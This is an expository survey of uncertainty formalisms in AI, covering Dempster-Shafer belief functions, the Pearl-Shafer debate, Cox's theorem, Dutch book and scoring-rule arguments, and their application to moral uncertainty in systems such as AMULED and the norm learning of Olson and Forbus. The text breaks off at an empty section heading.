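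The theory also handles if-then rules poorly. Suppose we believe to degree 0.7 that a Jewish person will observe the biblical ban on pork, and to degree 0.9 that a Muslim will. Joe is one or the other. By common sense, our belief that Joe avoids pork should be between 0.7 and 0.9. The usual way of writing rules as belief functions gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, because proving the conclusion requires both rules to hold. If we replace the first rule with four more detailed ones for different branches of Judaism, with strengths of 0.999, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the belief drops below 0.06, so learning more about Jewish practice makes the program less able to predict what Joe will do.

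Pearl used an old puzzle about three prisoners to object to the theory's method of updating. In Shafer's telling, one of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, each with a probability of one in three. Art persuades a guard to name another prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl. If Art is the condemned man, the guard could have named either Bob or Carl, and we don't know how he would choose. The probability that Art will die could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1/2 and a plausibility of 1/2 that Art will die. The gap between belief and plausibility was supposed to represent ignorance, but it is now zero, although nobody has learned anything about how the guard chooses.

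### The replies

Shafer defended belief functions by arguing that the probability Pearl wanted sometimes does not exist, because nobody has the evidence to construct it. His example in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* is a witness named Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. He has no useful statistics about trees falling on his car, but 90% of witnesses like Betty have been reliable. That gives him a belief of 0.9 that a tree fell. The other 0.1 goes to the whole frame, which covers both possibilities, because a tree may or may not have fallen if Betty is unreliable. Shafer has used a probability for one question, whether Betty is reliable, to support a belief about another, whether a tree fell.

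Shafer did not accept the prisoner puzzle as a counterexample. Dempster's rule requires independent sources, and Shafer took independence to rule out systematic bias in how the sources interact. The guard's information is biased because he would never name Art. Shafer pointed out that Bayesians get the same wrong answer if they condition only on "Carl will be released" and ignore how they learned it. He thought the sandwich principle applied only when we know in advance that we will learn either a particular fact or its opposite.

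Shafer had explained the rule's failure for the prisoners by distinguishing links between evidence and conclusion that hold only in the case at hand from links that hold permanently. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl found this distinction hard to define or test, and asked for a version that would exclude the prisoners example without excluding most practical uses. He also imagined Art asking 1,000 guards, none of whom knows about the others, and all of them naming Carl. The obvious explanation is that they could not name Bob because Bob is the condemned man, but Dempster's rule still gives Art and Bob 1/2 each.

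The other participants defended the theory in different ways. According to Pearl, Gregory Provan suggested judging it as a procedure for weighing conflicting arguments, and thought it would then be right in some cases where Pearl had called it wrong. Pearl wanted to see those cases analyzed first. Enrique Ruspini and two colleagues said that Dempster's rule did not apply because the guard's answer depended on who was guilty. Pearl replied that evidence is useful only if it depends on the truth in some way. Nic Wilson conceded more than the others, agreeing that Dempster's rule assumes a kind of independence that doesn't suit conflicting if-then rules, but he doubted that the sandwich principle held for all plausible reasoning.

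Philippe Smets denied that belief functions needed any link to probability, and defended one of the theory's stranger results. Suppose somebody will choose one of three killers by an unknown method, and each killer independently has a 20% chance of using a gun. The theory gives a belief of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 that the chosen killer will use a gun. Smets argued that this made sense if the chooser preferred knives and knew in advance which weapon each killer would pick. Pearl asked whether the theory could express the knowledge that nobody can see the future.

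Pearl had the stronger case against using Dempster-Shafer belief as a guide to action. But Shafer's witness example describes a common situation, in which we know more about a source's reliability than about the matter it describes. The theory is most attractive for that kind of evidence.

### The cost of computing and the step to a decision

Gordon and Shortliffe knew that the theory could require a lot of computation. A frame with four answers has 15 non-empty subsets, and one with 20 answers has more than a million. INTERNIST, a program for internal medicine, covered about 600 diseases. If patients can have several at once, the frame must list every combination of diseases, so it has 2^600 answers and 2 to the power 2^600 subsets. Gordon and Shortliffe called the implications "harrowing", though they noted that the evidence in a given case might involve only a few of these subsets.

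Jeffrey Barnett had found a faster method in 1981 for cases where each piece of evidence supports or opposes a single answer. A program can then combine the evidence in a convenient order, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of answers. MYCIN's existing rules had this form. But the method excludes evidence about groups of diseases, and handling such evidence was the theory's main attraction. Gordon and Shortliffe admitted that reasoning about groups as well would make the computing time grow exponentially again, and they left the problem to later work.

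A program that has computed every belief and plausibility still needs a rule for turning them into probabilities before it can act, because calculating expected utility requires one probability for each outcome. Smets proposed dividing each set's mass equally among its members. In the jaundice example after the first finding, hepatitis receives half of 0.6 and a quarter of 0.4, or 40%. Cirrhosis also receives 40%, and the gallstone and the cancer 10% each. Another method, used in the R Project's example, rescales the plausibilities so that they sum to 1. This gives about 36% to each of the first two diseases and 14% to each of the others. If a treatment for cirrhosis is worth giving only when the probability of cirrhosis exceeds 38%, the program would give it under Smets's method but not under the other, on the same evidence.

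Both methods make the kind of equal division that the theory was supposed to avoid, but only when someone has to decide. Pearl proposed instead to turn each piece of evidence into a likelihood ratio and combine it with starting probabilities using Bayes' rule. Evidence that supports a claim to degree p becomes a ratio of 1 / (1 − p), as in Heckerman's reading of positive certainty factors. Pearl thought belief functions might still be useful for recording what people say about evidence, because someone who is "only 20% sure" of a claim usually means to support it. But he asked why a program should use the full theory if it must eventually convert everything to probabilities.

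### Learning a community's norms from testimony

In 2024 Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University proposed a method for learning whether a community thinks an act is obligatory, optional or impermissible. Their frame has only these three answers, so the amount of computation is not an obstacle. The method learns what people believe, and Olson and Forbus warned against using it to guide an AI system's own conduct without separate moral safeguards.

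Olson and Forbus chose belief functions for a reason similar to the one in Shafer's story about Betty. They argued that we have no sensible starting probabilities for other people's private moral beliefs, but that we can estimate how likely a speaker is to be honest in a given setting. They suggested that listeners do this by asking how often they themselves would say what they really thought in the same position. An AI system has no such experience, a problem that Olson and Forbus acknowledged but did not solve.

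In their example, a visitor to an island wants to know whether people there must wear shoes in public. Mary, a resident, whispers in the library that you don't have to. This leaves open whether shoes are optional or forbidden, so her statement supports the set {optional, impermissible}. The visitor considers her 90% reliable. A barista named Demarcus then shouts at a customer to put on shoes, but his boss has just scolded him, so the visitor considers his statement only 30% reliable.

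| | Mary: not required (0.9) | Mary: uncommitted (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | Conflict, 0.27 | Obligatory, 0.03 |
| Demarcus: uncommitted (0.7) | Not required, 0.63 | Uncommitted, 0.07 |

After normalization, "not required" has a belief of 0.86 and a plausibility of 0.96. The method accepts a norm when the midpoint between the two is at least 0.9. Here the midpoint is 0.91, so the visitor concludes that the islanders do not require shoes.

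That conclusion depends on normalization. Ronald Yager had proposed a rule that gives the conflicting mass to the whole frame instead. Under his rule, "not required" would have a belief of 0.63, a plausibility of 0.97 and a midpoint of 0.80, so the visitor would not accept it. The starting probabilities also matter more than the method makes apparent. If we convert the two statements to likelihood ratios, as Pearl recommended, they favor "not required" by 7 to 1. Someone who started at 50% would reach 87.5%, while someone who gave each of the three answers one-third would reach about 93%. These figures fall on opposite sides of the 0.9 threshold, which Olson and Forbus said they had chosen arbitrarily.

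The method changes Dempster's rule in two ways. If a source leaves no doubt, the method discounts it, by 10% by default. This prevents one speaker from overruling everyone else and fixes the problem in Zadeh's example. Oddly, though, it lowers a perfectly reliable speaker to 0.9, while a speaker with a reliability of 0.99 stays at 0.99 because that figure already leaves some doubt. Discounting every source would avoid this.

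The second change stops the method from counting the same statement twice. Olson and Forbus treated this as a basic requirement, since thinking about Mary's remark again should not make the visitor more confident. But the safeguard only excludes statements that the method has already used. If one boss ordered ten baristas to shout about shoes, the method would count their statements as ten separate pieces of evidence, just as several news reports based on one phone call can look independent.

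Olson and Forbus evaluated their theory with proofs rather than data from real speakers. They proved that the method satisfies their requirements, runs in time proportional to the amount of testimony, and never accepts two incompatible norms at once. The last result is useful for a program that has to predict behavior, but it assumes that the community has one belief to discover.

Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents say that shoes are not required and 40 say that they are. If each speaker has a reliability of 0.5, Dempster's rule gives "not required" a belief of about 0.999999, and the uncommitted mass almost disappears. With ten speakers divided six to four, the belief would be only 0.80, so adding speakers in the same proportions increases the calculated support for the town agreeing that shoes are not required. This would be reasonable if the residents were imperfect witnesses to a single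 fact, such as what a local law says, but it is a serious mistake if they are honestly reporting their own different opinions. The frame could include "the residents disagree", but then each statement would have to count as evidence about one resident's view rather than the whole town's.

### Fusing five moral perspectives

Another system applies Dempster-Shafer theory to disagreement between moral theories. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) describes AMULED, which adds moral feedback to an agent that has already learned a task by trial and error. A language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main tests, reads a description of the agent's situation and answers from five perspectives: consequentialist, deontological (based on duties and rules), virtue, care and social justice. Each prompt tells the model to put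 all its credence in one perspective and to give every available action a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

The fusion method, which Fuyuan Xiao developed for combining readings from sensors, works as follows:

1. It measures how far each perspective's probabilities are from those of the other four, and gives more weight to perspectives that are closer to the rest.
2. It also gives more weight to perspectives that spread their probability over more actions.
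3. It takes the weighted average of the five sets of probabilities.
4. It combines this average with itself four times by Dempster's rule.

The result for each action becomes part of the agent's reward. Another part penalizes the agent for departing too far from what it first learned, so it does not forget its original task.

Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED in two simple simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a grid of 64 squares to fetch milk. On the way, it should pass five crying babies to comfort them and avoid six sleeping ones. In the second, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, stay in its lane where possible, and pick up elderly women trapped in traffic.

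The results were mixed but mostly favorable to AMULED. With the babies, it did better than an agent trained on simulated human feedback, but an agent with a reward handwritten for the task did best. Some of AMULED's errors came from poor spatial reasoning. The language model would write that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would be wrong, then go right anyway to get closer to the milk. On the road, the agent with the handwritten reward rescued many women but collided and changed lanes too often. AMULED rescued fewer women than that agent but more than the one trained on simulated human feedback, and it balanced the goals better than either. It still collided more often than the original agent, which ignored the women.

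Dubey and colleagues also tried replacing the fusion step with a majority vote, a plain average or the highest probability any perspective gave. Over 50 runs of each task, their method did best overall, though not at avoiding lane changes. These tests show that the feedback can steer an agent toward goals its designers chose. They provide little evidence about handling moral uncertainty, because the designers decided in advance which behavior was right, and moral theories would hardly disagree about whether to wake a baby. Dubey and colleagues left comparison with people's moral judgments to future work and recommended the system only for routine, low-stakes tasks.

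Dempster-Shafer theory can assign probability to a set of actions without dividing it among them, but AMULED does not use this distinctive feature. The language model must divide all its probability among single actions. It therefore cannot represent a perspective that has no view, or one that favors two actions over the rest without preferring either of the two. With probabilities assigned this way, Dempster's rule multiplies them and rescales the results. Combining an average with itself four times raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling, so an average of 60% for one action and 40% for another becomes about 88% and 12%.

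This sharpening would make sense if five independent witnesses had examined the same fact and reached the same conclusion. But here one language model gives all five answers, from nearly identical prompts. If it misjudges where a baby is, all five perspectives can repeat the error, and they will get more weight because they agree. The perspectives also overlap in content, since the instructions for both the consequentialist and social-justice perspectives mention inequality.

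The repeated combination would be questionable even with five separate models, because it treats one average as five independent sources. Olson and Forbus ruled out this kind of repetition in their requirements. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* offers a more general rule that lets the user specify how the masses of two sources go together instead of multiplying them. Under this rule, combining exact copies leaves the 60% unchanged. Somebody still has to work out how dependent the sources are, as the builder of a Bayesian network must. AMULED's sharper numbers may have helped the agent learn by giving it a clearer signal, but that would not make them accurate credences.

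The method can also produce more confidence when perspectives strongly disagree than when they all lean weakly the same way. Suppose three of five perspectives are certain that an action is right and the other two are certain that the alternative is. The majority receives more weight because its members agree, so the average is about 69% to 31%, and the repeated combination turns this into 98% to 2%. If all five had instead favored the action by 60% to 40%, the result with equal weights would have been only 88% to 12%.

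The weights especially penalize a lone perspective on which an action is certain to be a serious wrong. It loses weight for disagreeing with the others, and again for concentrating its probability on one alternative. This may be sensible for sensors, because a reading far from all the others often comes from a faulty sensor, but a moral theory that disagrees with the rest may be the one that correctly identifies the action as wrong. Methods based on expected choiceworthiness would instead weight each theory by the credence it deserves and count how much is at stake according to that theory.

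Smets's version of Dempster's rule skips normalization and leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set, where a user can see it. If we applied it directly to the five original answers in the three-to-two case, all the mass would be on the empty set. The result would favor neither action, and the designers would have to decide what the agent should do when the perspectives contradict one another.

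## Must degrees of belief be probabilities, even about moral claims?

By the mid-1980s, critics of certainty factors and belief functions had found many cases where those schemes gave absurd answers. But each case showed only that one scheme failed in one situation, and some defenders of probability wanted a general result. They argued that anyone who assigns numbers to beliefs must follow the laws of probability or be irrational in some definite way. Their arguments concerned facts. If they also hold for moral claims, an AI system that gives 70% credence to "this lie would be wrong" must give 30% to "this lie would not be wrong".

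### Cheeseman's defense

Peter Cheeseman, a researcher at SRI, stated this view most boldly. His *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that certainty factors, belief functions and fuzzy logic were all unnecessary because "probability is all that is needed". He thought their inventors had mistakenly read probability as frequency rather than as a degree of belief. On that second reading, two people with different evidence can have different probabilities without either being wrong.

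One of Cheeseman's targets was the story of the MYCIN expert who accepted 0.7 as the strength of the evidence for streptococcus but would not accept 0.3 as the strength of the evidence against it. Cheeseman supplied the missing starting probability, assuming 1% for the sake of argument. The findings then raise the probability of streptococcus from 1% to 70% and lower the probability of everything else from 99% to 30%. Since the 30% is a decrease from 99%, it is not evidence against streptococcus, and the expert could have accepted both figures as probabilities.

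Cheeseman also answered the charge that a single number cannot express ignorance. Suppose a black box is about to print a string of digits, and we know nothing else about it. The probability that the first digit is a 7 is 10%. The box then prints 10,000 digits, 1,000 of each, in no noticeable order, and the probability that the next one is a 7 is still 10%. But we have learned a lot, and we now expect further digits to move the figure much less. Cheeseman represented this with a standard deviation around the 10%, which starts large and falls to about 0.3 percentage points. The standard deviation makes no difference to someone who must bet now, but someone who could watch more digits first needs both numbers to judge whether waiting is worthwhile.

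The weak point is the initial 10%, which comes from dividing belief equally among ten possibilities, because the result depends on how we list them. Cheeseman acknowledged that five unexplained "concepts" would get one-fifth each, and that splitting one of them in two would change this to one-sixth each. He thought the problem disappeared once the concepts stood for physically distinct outcomes. That condition holds for digits but not for moral theories. Suppose someone divides credence equally among Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being). Utilitarianism then gets one-third. If they instead list two versions of utilitarianism, one that judges individual acts and one that judges general rules, utilitarianism gets half in total, and we can't find out by experiment which list is right.

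### Cox's theorem

Cheeseman relied on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox had published in 1946. Cox asked what properties any numerical measure of belief should have, without assuming that it was a probability. He required that belief in "Q and R" be a function F of only two numbers, the belief in Q and the belief in R supposing that Q is true.

Now take three claims, Q, R and S. Let x be the belief in Q, y the belief in R given Q, and z the belief in S given both. We can combine x and y first and then bring in z, or combine y and z first and then bring in x. Both routes lead to the belief in all three claims together, so they must agree:

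F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is continuous and increases with each of its inputs, it must be multiplication, up to a change of scale. Cox also required that belief in "not Q" depend only on belief in Q and fall as belief in Q rises. On a suitable scale, the two beliefs must then sum to 1. Under Cox's theorem, a program that stores the logarithms of probabilities and adds them instead of multiplying is using the same system on a different scale.

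The result was still little known in AI forty years later, when Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986) set out the seven properties it rests on in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*. Anyone who accepts all seven must accept probability, so the paper examined which properties each rival scheme gave up.

| Property | Requirement | Schemes that depart from it |
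|---|---|---|
| Clarity | An all-knowing observer could say whether the proposition is true | Fuzzy logic for vague events |
| Scalar continuity | One real number represents each degree of belief | Belief functions |
| Completeness | Every well-defined proposition can have a degree of belief | Belief functions |
| Context dependency | Belief in one proposition can depend on belief in others | None |
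| Hypothetical conditioning | Belief in "Q and R" follows from belief in Q and belief in R given Q | Fuzzy logic that takes the smaller of two degrees |
| Complementarity | Belief in "not Q" falls as belief in Q rises | Belief functions |
| Consistency | Logically equivalent propositions get equal belief | None |

They classed the original certainty-factor model as self-contradictory, and Heckerman's repaired version as a special case of probability.

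Zadeh did not accept that a claim must be precisely defined before we can give it a probability. He asked for the probability of drawing a large ball from an urn that contains approximately some number of balls, several of them large. The question has no exact answer until somebody decides what "large" and "several" mean. Horvitz and colleagues reported the usual reply, that we can always replace a vague claim with a precise one and be uncertain about that instead. They also objected to vagueness when much was at stake, and imagined a doctor telling a nervous patient that cancer is "somewhat likely" but that patients "usually" survive the operation. The dispute continued a few years later in *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, where Clark, Baldwin and colleagues discussed whether different kinds of uncertainty need different methods. Even David Spiegelhalter, who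 had helped to make Bayesian networks practical, wrote there that probability did not suit everything people call uncertainty.

Shafer objected to completeness. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the example of Fred, who speaks truthfully about 80% of the time and otherwise says whatever comes to mind. When Fred announces that the streets are slippery, Shafer gives that claim a degree of belief of 0.8. Bayes' theorem also requires a starting probability that the streets are slippery and the probability that Fred is right when he is careless. If a careless Fred is right half the time, a starting probability of 50% gives a final probability of 90%, but a starting probability of 10% gives only 50%. Shafer would leave out the two extra probabilities, but Horvitz and colleagues replied that most decision analysts would insist on them once a decision depended on them.

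Didier Dubois and Henri Prade worked on an alternative called possibility theory. In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013), first presented in 1988, they pointed out that Cox's result holds only if F is strictly increasing. Taking the smaller of two numbers, as MYCIN did for "and", satisfies the equation above but is not strictly increasing. With beliefs of 0.4 and 0.9, raising the 0.9 to 0.95 leaves the result at 0.4. Someone who finds that acceptable can reject Cox's conclusion, but they must also accept that two heads in a row are as believable as one, since the smaller of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5.

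Joseph Halpern found a gap in looser statements of the theorem. If there are only finitely many propositions, only finitely many combinations of x, y and z occur, so the equation restricts F only at those points. In *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011), first published in 1999, he constructed a finite case that meets Cox's stated requirements but whose degrees of belief cannot be rescaled into probabilities. One repair is to assume the equation for all values of x, y and z. Halpern acknowledged in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that Cox had seen the need for this. Another repair requires so many propositions that degrees of belief come arbitrarily close to every value. This excludes any scale with finitely many levels, including one with the four or five degrees of strength that the MYCIN team thought were enough for experts. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*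 (2017) describes how later authors made Cox's hidden requirements explicit and weakened some of the others. The theorem is therefore sound, but less general than its defenders in the 1980s made it seem.

### Sure losses and avoidable errors

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that degrees of belief should be probabilities. Suppose a doctor believes to degree 0.7 that an infection is streptococcal and to degree 0.2 that it is not, and will buy or sell bets at the matching prices. She will then sell a ticket that pays $100 if the infection is streptococcal for $70, and one that pays $100 if it is not for $20. Someone who buys both gives her $90. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she owes $100 and loses $10 either way. If her two figures summed to more than 1, the bettor could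 profit by selling her the tickets instead, so she avoids a sure loss only if the figures sum to exactly 1.

The argument assumes that the doctor's degree of belief fixes one price at which she would either buy or sell. It also assumes that she values money in proportion to its amount, that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values, and that accepting a sure loss reveals a fault in her beliefs. A defender of belief functions can reject the single price. A belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 0.8 might mean that she would pay up to $70 for the ticket on streptococcus but would sell it for no less than $80. Her prices for the other ticket would be $20 and $30. Anyone buying both tickets from her would then pay at least $110 for a certain $100.

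The statistician Dennis Lindley also used scoring rules, which penalize stated beliefs by how far they are from the truth. The quadratic rule penalizes each figure by the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. The table compares the doctor's figures with a pair that sums to 1.

| Degrees of belief | Penalty if streptococcal | Penalty if not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 | 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 |
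| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |

The doctor's figures do worse in both cases, so she could have known before any test that the other pair would be more accurate. Lindley showed in 1982 that a similar result holds for a wide class of scoring rules, sometimes after a change of scale like the one in Cox's theorem. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) challenged his opponents, maintaining that probability could do anything their methods could do, and do it better.

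This argument doesn't involve money, but it assumes that each claim has a true answer, that each belief is a single number and that the scoring rule is of the right kind. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, both pairs would score 0.5 in one case and 1.5 in the other, and the doctor's figures would be no worse. Defenders exclude that rule because it rewards exaggeration. Under it, someone who is 70% sure of a claim expects the smallest penalty from reporting 100%. But calculating an expected penalty from the 70% already treats it as a probability. In *Scoring rules*, the philosopher John Norton made a general complaint of this kind, that the premises of such proofs covertly assume that degrees of belief must be probabilities.

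### Betting on utilitarianism

*Bayesian Variations* (Vallinder 2018), a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, examines whether three standard arguments that degrees of belief must be probabilities also apply to moral claims. Two of them are the Dutch book argument and the accuracy argument, which uses scoring rules.

No bookmaker could settle a bet on whether utilitarianism is true. Vallinder replied that some factual bets have the same problem, since nobody could collect on a bet about how fast the universe will expand after all intelligent life has died out. We can at least imagine God announcing whether utilitarianism is true. That seems to be enough, because the betting argument does not depend on a real bettor. It uses prices to reveal a conflict between beliefs, and degrees of belief of 0.7 in utilitarianism and 0.2 in its negation conflict in the same way as the doctor's.

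Money is a harder problem, because a dollar might matter more if utilitarianism is true than if some egalitarian theory is. A bettor who cares about morality may therefore have reason to set different prices. Vallinder borrowed from the philosopher David Christensen an imaginary character who values money in proportion to its amount and cares about nothing else. This person's prices reveal beliefs without interference from moral concerns. But as Vallinder acknowledged, the argument then works only if someone can rationally bet against their own moral convictions.

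Many philosophers also think that if utilitarianism is true, it is true in every possible world. A bet against it would then be bound to lose, and the Dutch book argument would seem to show that anyone less than certain of it is inconsistent. Vallinder avoided this conclusion by adopting Anna Mahtani's proposal that a loss counts as sure only if the person would lose under every interpretation of the nonlogical words in the claims. Someone in the early 19th century who bet that water is not H2O was bound to lose, but because of ignorance of chemistry rather than inconsistency.

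Scoring a credence requires an outcome, and we will never observe one for "utilitarianism is true". The argument from accuracy still applies, because it compares penalties under each possible answer without knowing which is correct. Credences of 0.75 in utilitarianism and 0.25 in its negation are closer to the truth than 0.7 and 0.2, whether or not utilitarianism is true. But nobody can observe whether 0.75 and 0.25 are better than 0.25 and 0.75. We can therefore use a scoring rule to show that a system's moral credences are inconsistent, but not to grade them as we would grade a weather forecaster's.

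The clarity property makes Cox's theorem harder to transfer to moral claims. An all-knowing observer could say whether an infection is streptococcal, but perhaps not whether a society is humane until somebody defines the word. In the discussion with Clark and colleagues, Jim Baldwin gave a humane society as an example of an incompletely defined concept and recommended fuzzy sets for such cases. He suggested reading a fuzzy degree as the share of people who would apply the word. On that reading, a degree of 0.6 measures agreement about a word and is not a credence.

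Vallinder found the third standard argument, which starts from preferences, the least convincing for moral claims. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent that person as maximizing expected utility with definite probabilities. But we can't infer the moral beliefs of someone who doesn't care about morality from their preferences. If we start instead from judgments about which option is morally better, given one's doubts, the theorem implies that the values of all the moral theories in question fit on a common scale, which many philosophers deny.

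### If moral claims are neither true nor false

These arguments all depend on the assumption that exactly one of a moral claim and its negation is true. Expressivists, in the simplest version of their view, hold that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing and does not state a fact. Neither a ticket on "stealing is wrong" nor one on "stealing is not wrong" would then pay, and someone who sold the pair for $90 would keep the money. A scoring rule could not measure how far a degree of belief was from the truth, because the claim would be neither true nor false.

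Expressivists also have to explain what moral confidence is. Vallinder discussed an argument by the philosopher Michael Smith, who noted that we can think murder much worse than theft and also be more confident that murder is wrong than that abortion is wrong. Disapproval varies only in strength, so it cannot represent both how serious a wrong is and how sure we are of it. MYCIN's certainty factors had a similar defect when they merged the probability of an infection with its danger.

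More elaborate versions may do better. Mark Schroeder analyzed both moral and factual statements as expressing an attitude of "being for" something, and Julia Staffel proposed giving this attitude degrees. A 50% credence that stealing is wrong would then mean being for, to degree 0.5, blaming people for stealing. Vallinder left open whether the laws of probability would follow from such a view, so his conclusions hold only if moral claims can be true or false.

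### What a 35% chance of utilitarianism could mean

Even if moral credences must be consistent, we still need to know what they measure. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli asked what it could mean to say that utilitarianism has a 35% chance of being true. It can't be a frequency, because utilitarianism is not true on some occasions and false on others. Nor can it be like a coin's chance of landing heads, if basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. The easiest answer is that the 35% is somebody's credence. Sepielli agreed that people have such credences but thought them unsuitable for assigning blame, because a Nazi's great confidence in his moral views does not excuse what he did. He also thought them unsuitable for guiding action, because people deciding what to do normally think about the problem, not about their own state of mind.

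Sepielli preferred what philosophers call epistemic probability. "I am 35% confident in utilitarianism" reports a fact about the speaker. "There is a 35% chance that utilitarianism is true" expresses the same confidence, but it is a claim about utilitarianism and can be mistaken even when the speaker is sincere. In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, he warned against confusing such probabilities with the agent's own credences.

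To show how a moral claim could have an intermediate probability, he gives the example of pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. One reason not to push him is the doctrine of double effect, according to which intending a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it. If that doctrine is false, pushing him is more likely to be right, but not certain to be, since there may be other reasons against it.

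It is hard to say which facts the probability of a moral claim may depend on. Relative to all the facts, every truth has a probability of 1. For a coin toss we can leave out future events, but moral truths have no dates. If careful thought alone can reveal them, they all seem equally available. Sepielli suggested that some moral knowledge is harder to gain than the rest, but did not develop the idea. Until somebody does, an AI system can assign a 35% chance to utilitarianism being true, but its users have no agreed standard for judging whether the figure should have been 20%.

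### Ranges in place of single numbers

The premise that every belief has one exact numerical value is the hardest to defend in ethics. Cox's theorem assumes it outright, the Dutch book argument requires it to set a betting price, and scoring rules require it to calculate a penalty.

Vallinder considered an argument that starts from judgments of the form "A is at least as likely as B" and shows that probabilities can represent them if they satisfy certain conditions. One condition is completeness, which requires a person to judge, for any two claims, that one is more likely or that both are equally likely. Vallinder doubted that rationality requires this, especially in ethics. Physicists know Planck's constant to at least ten significant figures, but if well-being and equality both matter, nobody is likely to learn with comparable precision how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.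 Without completeness, many sets of probabilities may fit a person's judgments, in which case the person has an imprecise credence. Vallinder concluded that precise moral credences are often permissible but not required.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argued against the stronger view that some evidence requires a range of probabilities. In an example from Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence doesn't seem to favor a probability of 44% that the next object is toothpaste over 21% or 78%, so defenders of ranges say any exact figure would be arbitrary. Carr replied that a range of 20% to 80% is arbitrary too, because the evidence doesn't favor it over 20% to 80.001%. If defenders answer that both ranges are permissible, someone who prefers exact numbers can say the same of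 several exact numbers. She proposed keeping a precise credence while being uncertain about which credence the evidence supports.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, granted that the endpoints are arbitrary but thought a range still less arbitrary than a single number. He gave the example of someone who cannot say whether a campaign to pause AI development would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. If that person's credence were exactly 50%, it should move above or below 50% with any small piece of evidence, such as an increase from 34,000 to 40,000 signatures on an open letter in favor of a pause. A person with a wide range around 50% can take the new signatures into account and still have no view. This seems a fair description of how people respond to many moral questions, despite Carr's objection to the endpoints.

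Ranges can also change too little in response to evidence. Suppose a coin comes from a factory that makes coins of every bias, and our credence in heads covers everything from 0 to 100%. We can picture the range as a committee whose members each hold a precise credence. Some members start out so sure the coin favors tails that they stay close to 0 even after 1,000 heads in a row, so the range hardly moves. Vallinder argued that this problem is much more general than philosophers had realized. An AI system that began with every possible credence in utilitarianism might respond just as little to arguments.

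The greatest practical difficulty is deciding how to act on a range of probabilities. Under a rule called maximality, one action is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability assignment the person's beliefs allow. Suppose an AI system's credence that an unconscious patient would want treatment to continue runs from 30% to 70%. Continuing is worth 100 if the patient would want it, stopping is worth 60 if the patient would not, and going against the patient's wishes is worth 0. Stopping has the higher expected utility at 30% (42 to 30) and continuing has the higher at 70% (70 to 18), so maximality permits both.

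A series of permitted choices can also forfeit a sure gain. In an example of Elga's, one bet wins $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. For someone whose credence runs from 20% to 80%, each bet is worth taking at one end of the range but not at the other, so maximality permits refusing first one and then the other. Anyone with a single credence would accept at least one.

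DiGiovanni suggested choosing among the permitted actions on other grounds, such as moral constraints that do not depend on consequences. This is reasonable when the doubt concerns an action's effects. But if the system is unsure whether those constraints are correct, using them to choose assumes an answer to the question the range was meant to leave open.

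## Acting on credences in rival moral theories

An AI system with credences in several moral theories needs a rule for choosing an action, whether or not those credences must be probabilities. The best-known rule is modeled on expected utility maximization. Each theory assigns every available action a choiceworthiness, a number for how strongly the theory favors it. An action's expected choiceworthiness is the average of these numbers, weighted by the system's credence in each theory, and the system chooses the action with the highest average.

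| Action | Theory 1 (credence 0.9) | Theory 2 (credence 0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −100 | 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system chooses B, although it is 90% confident that A is better. Two rival rules choose A. My Favourite Theory follows the theory with the highest credence. Variance voting first rescales each theory's scores so that they all have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Theory 1's scores for A and B become 1 and −1, and theory 2's become −1 and 1, so A gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and B gets −0.8. When there are only two actions and the rescaling uses only those two, the rescaling removes all information about how much is at stake, so variance voting always chooses the action with more credence behind it.

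MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argued that a rule should take the stakes into account whenever it can. Suppose one option is permissible according to a theory with 51% credence but gravely wrong according to a theory with 49%, while the other option is at worst slightly wrong. Taking the first option seems reckless. They also described a choice among three options under two equally credible theories. The first option is extremely wrong according to one theory, the second is extremely wrong according to the other, and the third is slightly wrong according to both. The third seems best, even though the person choosing it is certain it is wrong. They saw no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from other uncertainty, since nobody uses one decision theory for doubts about biology and another for doubts about history.

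### Comparing value across theories

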